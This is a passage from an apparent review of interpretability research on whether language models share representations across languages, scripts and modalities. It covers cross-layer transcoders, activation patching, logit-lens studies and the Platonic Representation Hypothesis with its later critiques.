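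To see how the model did this, the researchers built a stand-in for it with 30 million features, using a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the transcoders for CLIP. They calculated how strongly each feature affected later features and the answer, and drew a diagram of the strongest connections. Because the diagram describes the stand-in and not Claude itself, they tested its main steps by changing activity in Claude.

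The model processed all three sentences in much the same way. Features for small size became active on the word "small", "petit" or "小". Just before the answer, features for opposites became active, and together the two groups activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the sentence, partly from its opening quotation mark, and determined the language of the model's word for "large". Of the 27 features in the groups common to the three languages, 20 were active for all three sentences. Only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in all three diagrams, so the influence of the shared features differs between languages.

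The researchers then edited the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the output language separately:

| Part edited | Where | Features put in | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, at the last token | Features for synonyms | A synonym of "small" |
| Operand | Early features, at the word "small" | Features for heat | The opposite of "hot" |
| Output language | First few layers, at the last token | Features that detect another language | The opposite of "small" in that language |

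The features for synonyms and heat used in the edits came from English prompts, but the model still answered the French question in French and the Chinese question in Chinese. If Claude processed French separately, with its own features for heat, the English features would not have worked there. The edits resemble swapping single words in a sentence, but that resemblance alone doesn't show that the model combines symbols by rule.

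The researchers turned opposites into synonyms by setting the synonym features to six times their activation in the English prompt. The edit began to work at about four times, a threshold that was similar in all three languages, which suggests that the features have the same role in each. But the researchers call the strength unnatural, so the edit has the same limitation as clamping the bridge feature.

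The diagrams also miss an important step. The features for opposites seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing which earlier tokens the attention heads read from, and the method can't trace such changes. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from these.

### Measuring the overlap

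To estimate how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version, they recorded every feature that became active anywhere in the paragraph. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active features for two versions, the overlap is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

or the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one.

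Suppose an English paragraph activates 10 features in some layer and its French translation activates 8, with 6 in common. Together they activate 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 different features, so the overlap is 6/12, or 0.5. The measure is fairly strict, since 6 of the 8 French features are also active in English. Now suppose an unrelated French paragraph activates 8 features and shares only 2 with the English one. The overlap is then 2/16, or about 0.13. The researchers also made this second comparison because two texts on different subjects will always have some features in common.

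Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were shared much more often, as the semantic hub hypothesis predicts. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share a writing system.

The overlap measure treats a barely active feature like a very active one, and it can't show whether the model uses either.

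### Averaging a concept over languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching rather than feature editing, mainly on Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer language model from Meta. Each prompt contained five example translations followed by a word to translate, and the researchers measured the probability of each possible translation.

They wanted to distinguish two hypotheses. On the first, the model represents concept and language independently, so its activity for the German word for "book" is roughly a sum:

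$$z = z_{\text{BOOK}} + z_{\text{German}}$$

The alternative is that concept and language are *entangled*. The model would represent the German word as a German word and convert it into Italian using a procedure specific to that language pair. For ten languages, an entangled model would need 90 such procedures, one for each pair in each direction, while a model that kept the concept separate would need only ten ways of putting a concept into words, one per language.

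The researchers began with 200 pairs of prompts. In one example, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the activity at the last token of the source prompt into the same layer of the target prompt. The answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copy | Most likely answer | What the copied activity carried |
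|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Neither the language nor the concept |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian | The output language only |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian | The output language and the concept |

At the last token, the output language, Italian, is in place from about layer 12, and the concept to be expressed enters from about layer 16. This order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work that found the opposite order in factual recall.

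An entangled model could produce the same pattern, because it too could work out the output language from the examples before translating the word. The researchers therefore tested what happens when the model receives an average over several languages. They took prompts that contained the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged the activity at the last token of that word. They then put the average in place of the activity for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If concept and language are independent, averaging over $k$ prompts gives

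$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_{\text{BOOK}} + z_{\text{language } i}\right) = z_{\text{BOOK}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\text{language } i}$$

If a model represents a concept separately from the language expressing it, averaging its representations of the word for that concept in five languages preserves the concept and blurs only the language information. If the two are entangled, the average is a mixture of five different words that belongs to no language, and the model should not be able to translate it.

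The model translated well when given activity averaged over prompts in different languages. It gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than when the activity came from a single prompt. Averaging over prompts that all used the same two languages did not raise the probability in this way, so mixing languages seems to have caused the improvement. The researchers compare the averaging to a majority vote, in which the errors specific to each language cancel out.

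The five input languages included Chinese, the language of the answer, which may have helped. Another test avoids this problem. The researchers inserted averaged activity into a prompt asking for a definition, and the model defined the concept about as well as when given the word itself. This also worked for definitions in French, although none of the averaged prompts were in French. The averaging result for translation held in several other models too, including Aya 23, which was trained specifically to be multilingual.

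These results are strong evidence against complete entanglement, at least for simple concepts that have a word in every language tested. The averaging could hide a small interaction between concept and language. The researchers also didn't test concepts particular to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature.

### Shared grammar

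Languages differ more in grammar than in whether they have words for common objects such as books. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied properties such as number (singular or plural), gender and tense in 23 languages. For each property and language, they trained a linear probe to detect the property from the middle-layer activity of Llama 3 8B or Aya 23 8B. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features with the most influence on each probe.

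The lists for different languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 features, an overlap of 50 per cent on the measure Lindsey and colleagues used. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The overlap was similar in Llama 3, whose training text was more than 90 per cent English, and in Aya.

The researchers counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. Removing all of these features from Llama 3 reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the quarter that mattered in the most languages reduced it to 64 per cent, so a small group of widely shared features accounted for most of the drop. The dictionary was learned from mostly English text, which might favour features that English also uses, but the researchers checked that it reconstructed other languages well.

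They also clamped one feature at a time while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the intended property, such as turning the present tense into the past, and rarely changed other properties. For some properties, clamping one feature wasn't enough. The researchers had to adjust the feature's strength for each property and language, often to well above its normal range, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the model's writing, so the overlap between the lists probably overstates how much of the process of producing text is shared across languages.

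Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, compared the circuits that language models use for English and Chinese. One task was to complete a text such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others stop the model from attending to it, and others copy the remaining name, Mary. BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, used mostly the same heads for the same steps in both languages. The correlation between how often each head was active in English and in Chinese was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between this task and a different one in English. Two models, one trained on English and the other on Chinese, also had similar circuits, although each had a type of head that the other lacked.

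The circuits for English and Chinese differ where the grammars differ. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", the English verb must change to "walked", but a Chinese verb keeps the same form. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model that is good at both languages, the heads that copy the verb were important for both, while later components that change its form were important only for English. Switching off the last few feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, reduced the model's preference for the past tense in English from 97 to 47 per cent, no better than guessing. In Chinese, the right verb was the model's top answer about 25 per cent of the time before and 24 per cent after.

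Two attention heads that suppress the present tense in English also promote Chinese verbs with 了, a marker of completed action, even though the model hardly uses one of these heads in Chinese. A component can therefore represent something in two languages even if the model uses it in only one.

### English in disguise?

Most language models learn mainly from English text, so the representation they share across languages might be English. In that case, a model given a French question would translate it, work out the answer in English and translate the answer back.

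The main evidence for this comes from the logit lens, which applies a model's output step early. The step multiplies the activity $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ by a matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$P_\ell(\text{token } t) = \text{softmax}(U h_\ell)_t$$

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. They asked the models, for example, to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese, and tracked the probabilities of the Chinese word, "花", and its English equivalent, "flower". In the largest model, neither word had noticeable probability in layers 1 to 40. "Flower" dominated in layers 41 to 70, and "花" dominated in the last ten layers. The English word also tended to become probable before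 the correct one when the answer was in German, French or Russian.

Wendler and colleagues think the model probably isn't translating through English, although this result makes it look that way. The lens can only give results as tokens, so it misses any activity at right angles to the token directions. They measured how close the activity was to those directions, on a scale where a typical token scores 100 per cent. The score stayed at about 20 per cent through the English stage and rose to about 30 per cent as the answer changed to Chinese. Most of the activity in the English stage therefore had little to do with producing any word. They propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that the concept of a flower is closer to "flower" than to "花" because the model was trained on much more English.

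Other researchers have interpreted this result in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that models reason mainly in English, while Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, cite it as evidence for a code independent of any language. The lens may be too crude to show which interpretation is right. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) calls the lens evidence suggestive rather than causal, and reports that the lens could not distinguish Japanese from Chinese because the two share many characters. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) re-examines whether the method itself produces the hidden English.

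Schut and colleagues argue that English has a larger role than Wendler and colleagues allow. They had four models write whole sentences in other languages, and used the lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word had appeared in an earlier layer. For Mandarin, the English word had appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B and 41 per cent in Aya 23 35B. It often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya it rarely did for words like "the" and "of".

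Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards particular topics, using vectors made from sentences in different languages. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with vectors made from the language the model was writing in. They conclude that models make their key decisions in a representation space closest to English.

The steering result shows an English bias, but it also supports a shared code, because a vector made from English couldn't steer Chinese text if the two languages had separate codes. The English vectors may also have worked best because the models learned English from far more text and so represent its meanings more precisely. Another experiment in the same study fits the independent hypothesis of Dumas and colleagues quite well. When the researchers blended a model's activity for the same question in two languages, such as a question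 about the capital of Canada, the answers stayed about as accurate and only their language changed.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku's features are multilingual but that English is its default output language. The features for largeness connect more directly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on extra features for saying a word in a particular language. An English quotation mark also works differently from a French or Chinese one. It has little direct effect on the features for saying "large", but it suppresses other features that would otherwise suppress the English word.

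This account may also explain the lens results. If a multilingual feature is connected most strongly to an English word, applying the output step early will give that word, even if the feature is just as active in French and Chinese. The model would then pass through a state close to English without translating anything.

Models sometimes translate openly. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied AI agents that could use a translation tool, and found that they tended to translate tasks into English, plan in English and then answer. Taking the tool away made the three models that relied most on English behave less consistently across languages, but not the fourth. Models told to reason in the language of the task did so less than 1 per cent of the time. This shows that English is useful to models for planning, but a model could translate openly whatever form its internal representations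 take.

### One language in two scripts

Serbian is unusually well suited to testing whether features depend on how a text is written. Serbs use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert text from one to the other without changing the meaning, but a language model receives completely different tokens for each version. This is about as close as text can come to a change of modality.

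Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, tested five Gemma 3 models of different sizes on 30 sets of sentences. Each set contained a sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne compared the sparse-autoencoder features active at the last token of each, using the same overlap measure as Lindsey and colleagues:

| Comparison | Average overlap |
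|---|---|
| Same sentence in two scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase in one script | 0.54 |
| Sentence in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences in two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences in Serbian and English | 0.19 |

If two versions of a sentence activate equally many features, an overlap of 0.58 means that they share about 73 per cent of them. Unrelated sentences in different scripts share about 44 per cent. Larger models separated meaning from spelling better. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap for the same sentence in two scripts rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the overlap for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

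Karne concludes that a change of script matters less than a change of wording. The difference between 0.58 and 0.54 is small for 30 sets of sentences, so this conclusion is less certain than the large gap between related and unrelated sentences. Karne also argues that memorised pairs can't explain the results, because a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other would seldom appear together in training. But the shared-statistics explanation doesn't depend on such pairs. Serbs use both scripts about equally often for the same subjects, so each word occurs in similar contexts in both scripts, and a network could learn the match from those contexts. Karne measured only overlap, so the study doesn't show whether the models use the shared features to understand either script.

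### Features for one language

Some features respond to only one language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, using text in 15 languages. They counted a feature as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10 per cent of that language's tokens and in at least 98 per cent of its examples, and if no other language activated it even half as often.

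Only 540 features met these criteria, most of them in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. This roughly matches Claude 3.5 Haiku, where sharing is highest in the middle layers.

The model uses these features. Suppressing the features for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on the others. Strengthening them could make the model write in that language, although strengthening them too much made the text incoherent. Many of them seem to track the form of a language, such as its common suffixes, function words and phrase structures. Any theory would predict that a model represents these separately for each language.

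A few features appear to represent subjects instead. Two Korean features respond to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and a Thai feature responds to the word "Thailand". If these labels are right, some knowledge is tied to the language in which people usually write about it. But the search included only features that are active in nearly every example of a language, so a label like "King Sejong" can describe only a small part of what the feature responds to.

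The same rule would have excluded language-specific features that are seldom active, such as one for a rare Korean idiom. The total number of language-specific features is therefore not 540, and the low count can't show that nearly everything in the model is shared.

### Facts a model knows in only one language

Models often can't use a fact in Persian after learning it in English, which suggests that they don't keep all their knowledge in a representation shared by every language.

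In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B two-step questions, such as what the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship is. In English, the model went from Faris to the United States to Washington. In Italian, it went from Faris to Canada and answered Toronto, which isn't Canada's capital. Across a large set of such questions, its accuracy was 23.0 per cent in English, 20.0 per cent in Italian, 10.0 per cent in Japanese and 8.8 per cent in Hebrew.

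The researchers traced the circuits behind these answers and found many neurons that were important in several languages, including some that respond to the United States in English, Chinese and Arabic. The researchers think the model stores the facts but fails to retrieve them. In the Faris example, one attention head directed the model to its "America" neurons in English and to its "Canada" neurons in Italian. When the researchers greatly strengthened the "America" neurons and suppressed the "Canada" neurons, the model answered "Washington" in Italian.

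This edit shows that the shared neurons can produce the right answer in Italian, but because it supplies the step the model got wrong, it doesn't show that the model could have found the fact itself. The researchers then retrained the 40 attention heads they considered most responsible, using only Japanese examples, and average accuracy over eight languages rose from 15.3 to 18.6 per cent. Retraining the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead raised it to 17.6 per cent, about two thirds of the gain. Training on such questions seems to help wherever it is applied, which makes it less certain that a few faulty heads are the cause.

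A model might also do well in a second language because it learned the same facts from text in that language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed this possibility by continuing a model's training with no Persian text about the people and things in the test. The model scored 39.9 per cent for transfer from English to Persian, against a floor of 26.0 per cent, so some knowledge transferred but most did not. A baseline model showed almost none of this advantage, so the transferred facts were not simply easier.

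Newer models that reason at length before answering still have trouble using facts across writing systems, according to *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026). This doesn't contradict the Serbian result, because two sentences can activate many of the same features even if a fact the model learned through one script is hard to retrieve through the other.

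A defender of amodal symbols could reply that the model has one symbol for Anna Faris and sometimes fails to reach it from her name in a Persian sentence. That would explain a failure to recognise the name, but it is less convincing when the model recognises the name and can't retrieve the fact, because the symbol is supposed to connect the name to everything the model has learned about her. The shared-statistics reading explains the failures more easily, since it predicts that languages share most where their patterns of use are most alike. Common nouns and basic grammar occur in similar patterns in many languages, while facts about a particular actress may appear often in English and hardly at all in Persian.

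## Whether separately trained models converge on one representation

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from pictures and captions together, or from many languages at once, which may have pushed them to share features. A cleaner test compares a network trained only on pictures with one trained only on text. If both arrange dogs, bridges and pizzas in the same way, the match cannot have come from training on captioned pictures. In 2024, researchers reported partial matches between such networks and predicted that they would grow as models improved. Later work has confirmed the matches, but they are coarser than the prediction suggested, and whether they still grow depends on the models and captions tested.

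### The hypothesis and its first evidence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives and modalities differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. A photograph of a scene and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same events. According to the hypothesis, a network that models either images or text well enough will also model the events behind them.

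For their main test, the researchers took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They fed the captions to language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and the pictures to vision transformers of several sizes. Some of the vision models had learned to classify photographs, some to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and some, called DINOv2, to represent pictures without any labels. Others were versions of CLIP. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated an *alignment score*, which measures how similarly the two models arrange the same items. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

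The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures. The relationship was roughly linear, and larger vision models also tended to match better. CLIP matched the language models best, as expected since it learned from captions, and the match weakened after further training on category labels. Language models that matched DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

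### Counting shared neighbours

A vision model and a language model produce lists of numbers of different lengths, so nobody can compare a picture's list with a caption's list directly. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each item $i$, they found the $k$ pictures that the vision model places closest to picture $i$, and the $k$ captions that the language model places closest to caption $i$. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

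$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{picture}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{caption}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of picture-caption pairs in the set, which is called the *gallery*. Suppose the gallery has eight pairs, $k$ is 3, and item $i$ is a lighthouse. In the vision model, the three pictures nearest to the lighthouse show a chimney, a church tower and a sailing boat. In the language model, the three captions nearest to the lighthouse's caption describe a sailing boat, a harbour and a church tower. The two sets share the church tower and the sailing boat, so the lighthouse scores 2/3.

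That is less impressive than it sounds, because two unrelated models would also often share neighbours in such a small gallery. Each of the vision model's three neighbours has a 3 in 7 chance of being among the language model's three, so the chance level is 3/7, or 0.43. For $k$ neighbours in a gallery of $n$ items, it is $k/(n-1)$. Huh and colleagues used $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}024$, which gives a chance level of just under 0.01.

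The highest scores Huh and colleagues found were about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. This means the two models shared, on average, between one and two neighbours out of ten, which is 16 times what chance would produce. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between these scores and 1 was noise or a real difference between the models.

Two other measures are common. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) takes each model's table of similarities between all pairs of items and measures how well the two tables match. The result depends mostly on the few directions along which the items vary most, so CKA can be high for models that differ in the details. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. It counts every pair equally, so it can miss a match among close neighbours if the models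 differ on the much larger number of distant pairs. The mutual nearest-neighbour score has the opposite weakness, because it ignores distances and any items beyond the $k$ nearest.

Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and saw only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They argued that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. This argument is reasonable, but the clearest evidence for the hypothesis came from a measure they chose after CKA had shown little.

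### Larger models score higher by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger models can get higher alignment scores even if they have nothing in common.

One reason is width, the number of entries in each model's list. Imagine two models whose activity is pure noise, with $d_x$ and $d_y$ entries per item, each with a variance of 1. Any entry in one model will vary slightly in step with any entry in the other by accident. For $n$ items, the square of this accidental covariance averages $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_x d_y$ pairs of entries, so the squares add up to an average of

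$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

CKA divides this sum by the size of each model's activity, but the chance score still grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of items. The widest models in the 2024 test had about eight times as many entries as there were pictures. The mutual nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends on $k$, which the researcher sets.

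Depth also affects the score, because Huh and colleagues reported the best match over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 scores that arise by chance will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture gets a random one, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5 per cent of the scores exceed. The corrected score is

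$$s_{\text{cal}} = \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

or zero if $s$ is below the threshold. If the raw score were 0.40 and the threshold 0.25, for example, the corrected score would be 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models tested on the original 1,024 pictures, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the strength of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45. Plots of the corrected scores showed no systematic rise with model size. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to nearby items showed no alignment after the correction, so a vision model and a language model may both place the same two items close together, but at different distances.

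Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, which they present as a refinement of the Platonic one. It holds that networks converge on which inputs they represent close together. Two models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours for each input, but the reverse is not true.

### From a thousand pictures to 15 million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original gallery, which Gröger and colleagues kept, is too small. In a small gallery, both models may match a photograph of a car with the same poor neighbour because nothing is closer. In a large one, the models can make different but equally sensible matches: the vision model with another car in the same pose, and the language model with a caption about the same make of car.

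Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries and had DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA find their neighbours in larger and larger galleries, up to 15 million pairs from the web:

| Neighbours counted | Gallery of 1,024 | Gallery of 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The chance level also falls as the gallery grows, so even 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance. But Koepke and colleagues point out that two identical representations would have the same neighbours in a gallery of any size. A match of about 1 per cent is evidence that the models' representations have something in common, but very weak evidence that they are converging.

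Any two models might struggle to pick the same neighbour out of millions, so the study also compared models of the same modality. When only the single nearest neighbour counted, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored between 0.59 and 0.62 across all gallery sizes, and two DINOv2 models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Same-modality scores fell by half at most, while the score across modalities fell by a factor of about 50. The models in each of these pairs are closely related, which makes the comparison rather favourable to them. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which do not share a training recipe, matched less well, but their score also held up much better than the score between pictures and text.

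The fall in scores doesn't seem to come from a poor choice of models, layers or captions. It persisted with several other vision and language models, and when the researchers chose the best layers again for each gallery. Replacing a million Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores throughout, but they still fell as the gallery grew. Scores for text with video and text with sound also fell as galleries grew to as many as 100,000 pairs.

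Koepke and colleagues also found that the ten-neighbour score can fall for reasons that have little to do with the models. When they gave each picture a dozen or so captions, or each caption a dozen pictures, the score fell from more than 0.1 to about 0.01, while CKA and RSA barely changed on the same data. The extra pictures for one caption had become one another's nearest neighbours, but in the language model the caption's neighbours had to come from other captions. They treat this as a limitation of the score.

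### What counts as a local match

The two critiques seem to contradict each other because they mean different things by "local". Gröger and colleagues conclude that local agreement is what survives, while Koepke and colleagues report that local agreement collapses.

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the gallery. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent at every gallery size, the score stayed stable. But 1 per cent of 15 million is 150,000 pictures, which is more like a broad category than a neighbourhood. They argue that the local match that survived the correction and the overall match that disappeared are two measurements of the same coarse overlap. They add that the short Wikipedia captions limited how high the corrected scores could go.

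This is a convincing objection to the word "local", but it does not undermine the correction, which Koepke and colleagues also use. Both teams find that pictures and captions share more of their nearest 1 per cent of neighbours than chance would produce, though they disagree about whether this counts as convergence.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global is the wrong one. CKA covers the whole gallery and depends on distances, while the neighbour score covers a small area and ignores distances, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. The paper introduces a measure that covers the whole gallery but ignores distances. It uses each model's *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, and scores a pair of models by the share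 of links their trees have in common. After the correction, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and the score generally rose with model size.

This shows a wider match than Gröger and colleagues claimed, though perhaps only slightly wider. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so much of the tree is local. The rank correlation of 0.968 between the tree score and the neighbour score is therefore unsurprising.

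You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. They gave each shared link a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after scaling, and $\tau$ (a different quantity from the threshold above) sets how strict the test is. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the link counts for 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, for 0.39 when it is 0.1, and for almost nothing when it is 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original value, and the tree score fell almost in parallel. A stricter test has to lower the score, so the more informative result is that the advantage of larger models also shrank. On distances, then, You and colleagues support Gröger and colleagues. They used the same 1,024 pictures, so their study can't show whether the shared links would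 survive in a gallery of millions.

### Whether stronger models still match better

The hypothesis describes a trend, which needs testing on models released since early 2024. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line relating test scores to the match with DINOv2 for 19 of the original language models, then used it to predict the scores of 36 newer ones. The line had some predictive value for tests of common sense and text prediction. For science questions, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, it predicted scores worse than a simple average would have. Newer models that beat the best of the original ones on these tests did not match DINOv2 any better.

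Some newer models had received extra training to follow instructions or to reason, which might have moved them away from vision models, but newer models without such training did not follow the trend either. The choice of vision model is harder to rule out as a cause. Every comparison used DINOv2, in four sizes, and a fixed vision model may limit how well any language model can match it. Koepke and colleagues leave testing with both improving language models and improving vision models to future work.

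Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, offer a partial defence of the trend, and think that poor captions hide it. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, and calculated how the match correlated with the language models' scores on a test of general knowledge:

| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Short, machine-written | 0.26 |
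| Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Long, detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| The same detailed captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The shortened captions did nearly as well as the full ones, so length can't be the main reason. Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions have to be clean and describe what is visible. But with only 21 models, chance could account for part of the difference between 0.46 and 0.66.

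The two teams' results are compatible because Herbst and colleagues included some older and weaker models, and a correlation across the whole range can remain even if the strongest models have levelled off. Unlike Huh and colleagues, they found no significant correlation with arithmetic, and they suggest that the match reflects knowledge about the world more than general ability. They counted ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their defence applies only to the coarse match.

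Herbst and colleagues also report scores that are useful for comparison. Two models of the same modality reached about 0.5. With detailed captions, a vision model and a text model that had never been trained together could score above 0.3. CLIP's two encoders scored lower than that, even though they were trained to match pictures with captions. This can happen because CLIP's training doesn't require pictures and captions to have the same neighbours.

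### Broad categories and fine detail

Huh and colleagues had expected two models to match only as far as their inputs contain the same information. A photograph can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and a description can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They found that more detailed captions raised the score, but they didn't know whether the limit on shared information would matter in practice.

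Koepke and colleagues tested whether missing information in captions explains why vision and language models don't match more closely. They used ImageNet photographs with captions of up to about 1,000 words, and took the match between different vision models looking at the same photographs as a ceiling. If missing information were the whole problem, longer captions should have closed most of the gap between the cross-modal match and this ceiling. The cross-modal match improved at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the ceiling. Language models reading the same captions matched one another closely at every length. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information. Their acknowledgements mention disagreements with Phillip Isola, who proposed the convergence hypothesis with Huh.

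The size of the gap depends on the measure:

| Measure | Match between pictures and text, as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, within single categories | 77–85% |
| RSA, all photographs together | 51–58% |

CKA is high because it depends mostly on the few directions along which the photographs differ most. When the researchers kept only the top three directions in DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the RSA between the two models was 0.75. Adding the remaining directions reduced it to 0.55, while the same step lowered the RSA between two vision models by only 0.02. Each model needs the remaining directions to reproduce its own distances, so they aren't noise. They contain detail that vision models and language models arrange differently. Koepke and colleagues compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the distinct perceptual world in which each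 species lives.

The figures only partly support the researchers' summary that the models agree on categories and disagree within them. If the disagreement were mainly about detail within categories, RSA should be lowest there, but it was closer to the ceiling within categories than across all photographs. When the researchers averaged each category into a single point, the match was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models, so the arrangement of the categories also differs somewhat. The safest conclusion is that pictures and text share a few large distinctions, and that the match weakens as more of the structure is compared.

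### Translating directions between models

These scores describe how models arrange items, but they don't show whether one model could use another's representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tested this with interventions. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. An image classifier has a similar direction for each of its categories. They looked for a single *rotation* that would turn one model's directions into another's. A rotation changes where the directions point but keeps the angles between them the same.

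One test used 1,446 words to fit a rotation between a text-only Llama model and the image patches of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts pictures. The rotation was then applied to directions for words left out of the fitting, such as the step from "dog" to "elephant", and the result was added to one half of an image of two dogs. Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half alone in 92 per cent of tests, averaged over four language models. It never did so when the rotation was fitted to shuffled words.

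This result differs from that of Rajaram and colleagues' experiment, in which vectors made from the names of objects had no more effect on image positions than random ones. Among other differences in models and methods, Rajaram and colleagues inserted their vectors unchanged, while Murphy and Brostow translated theirs first. Information from text can therefore change a model's output about an image, even when the model encodes text and image patches differently.

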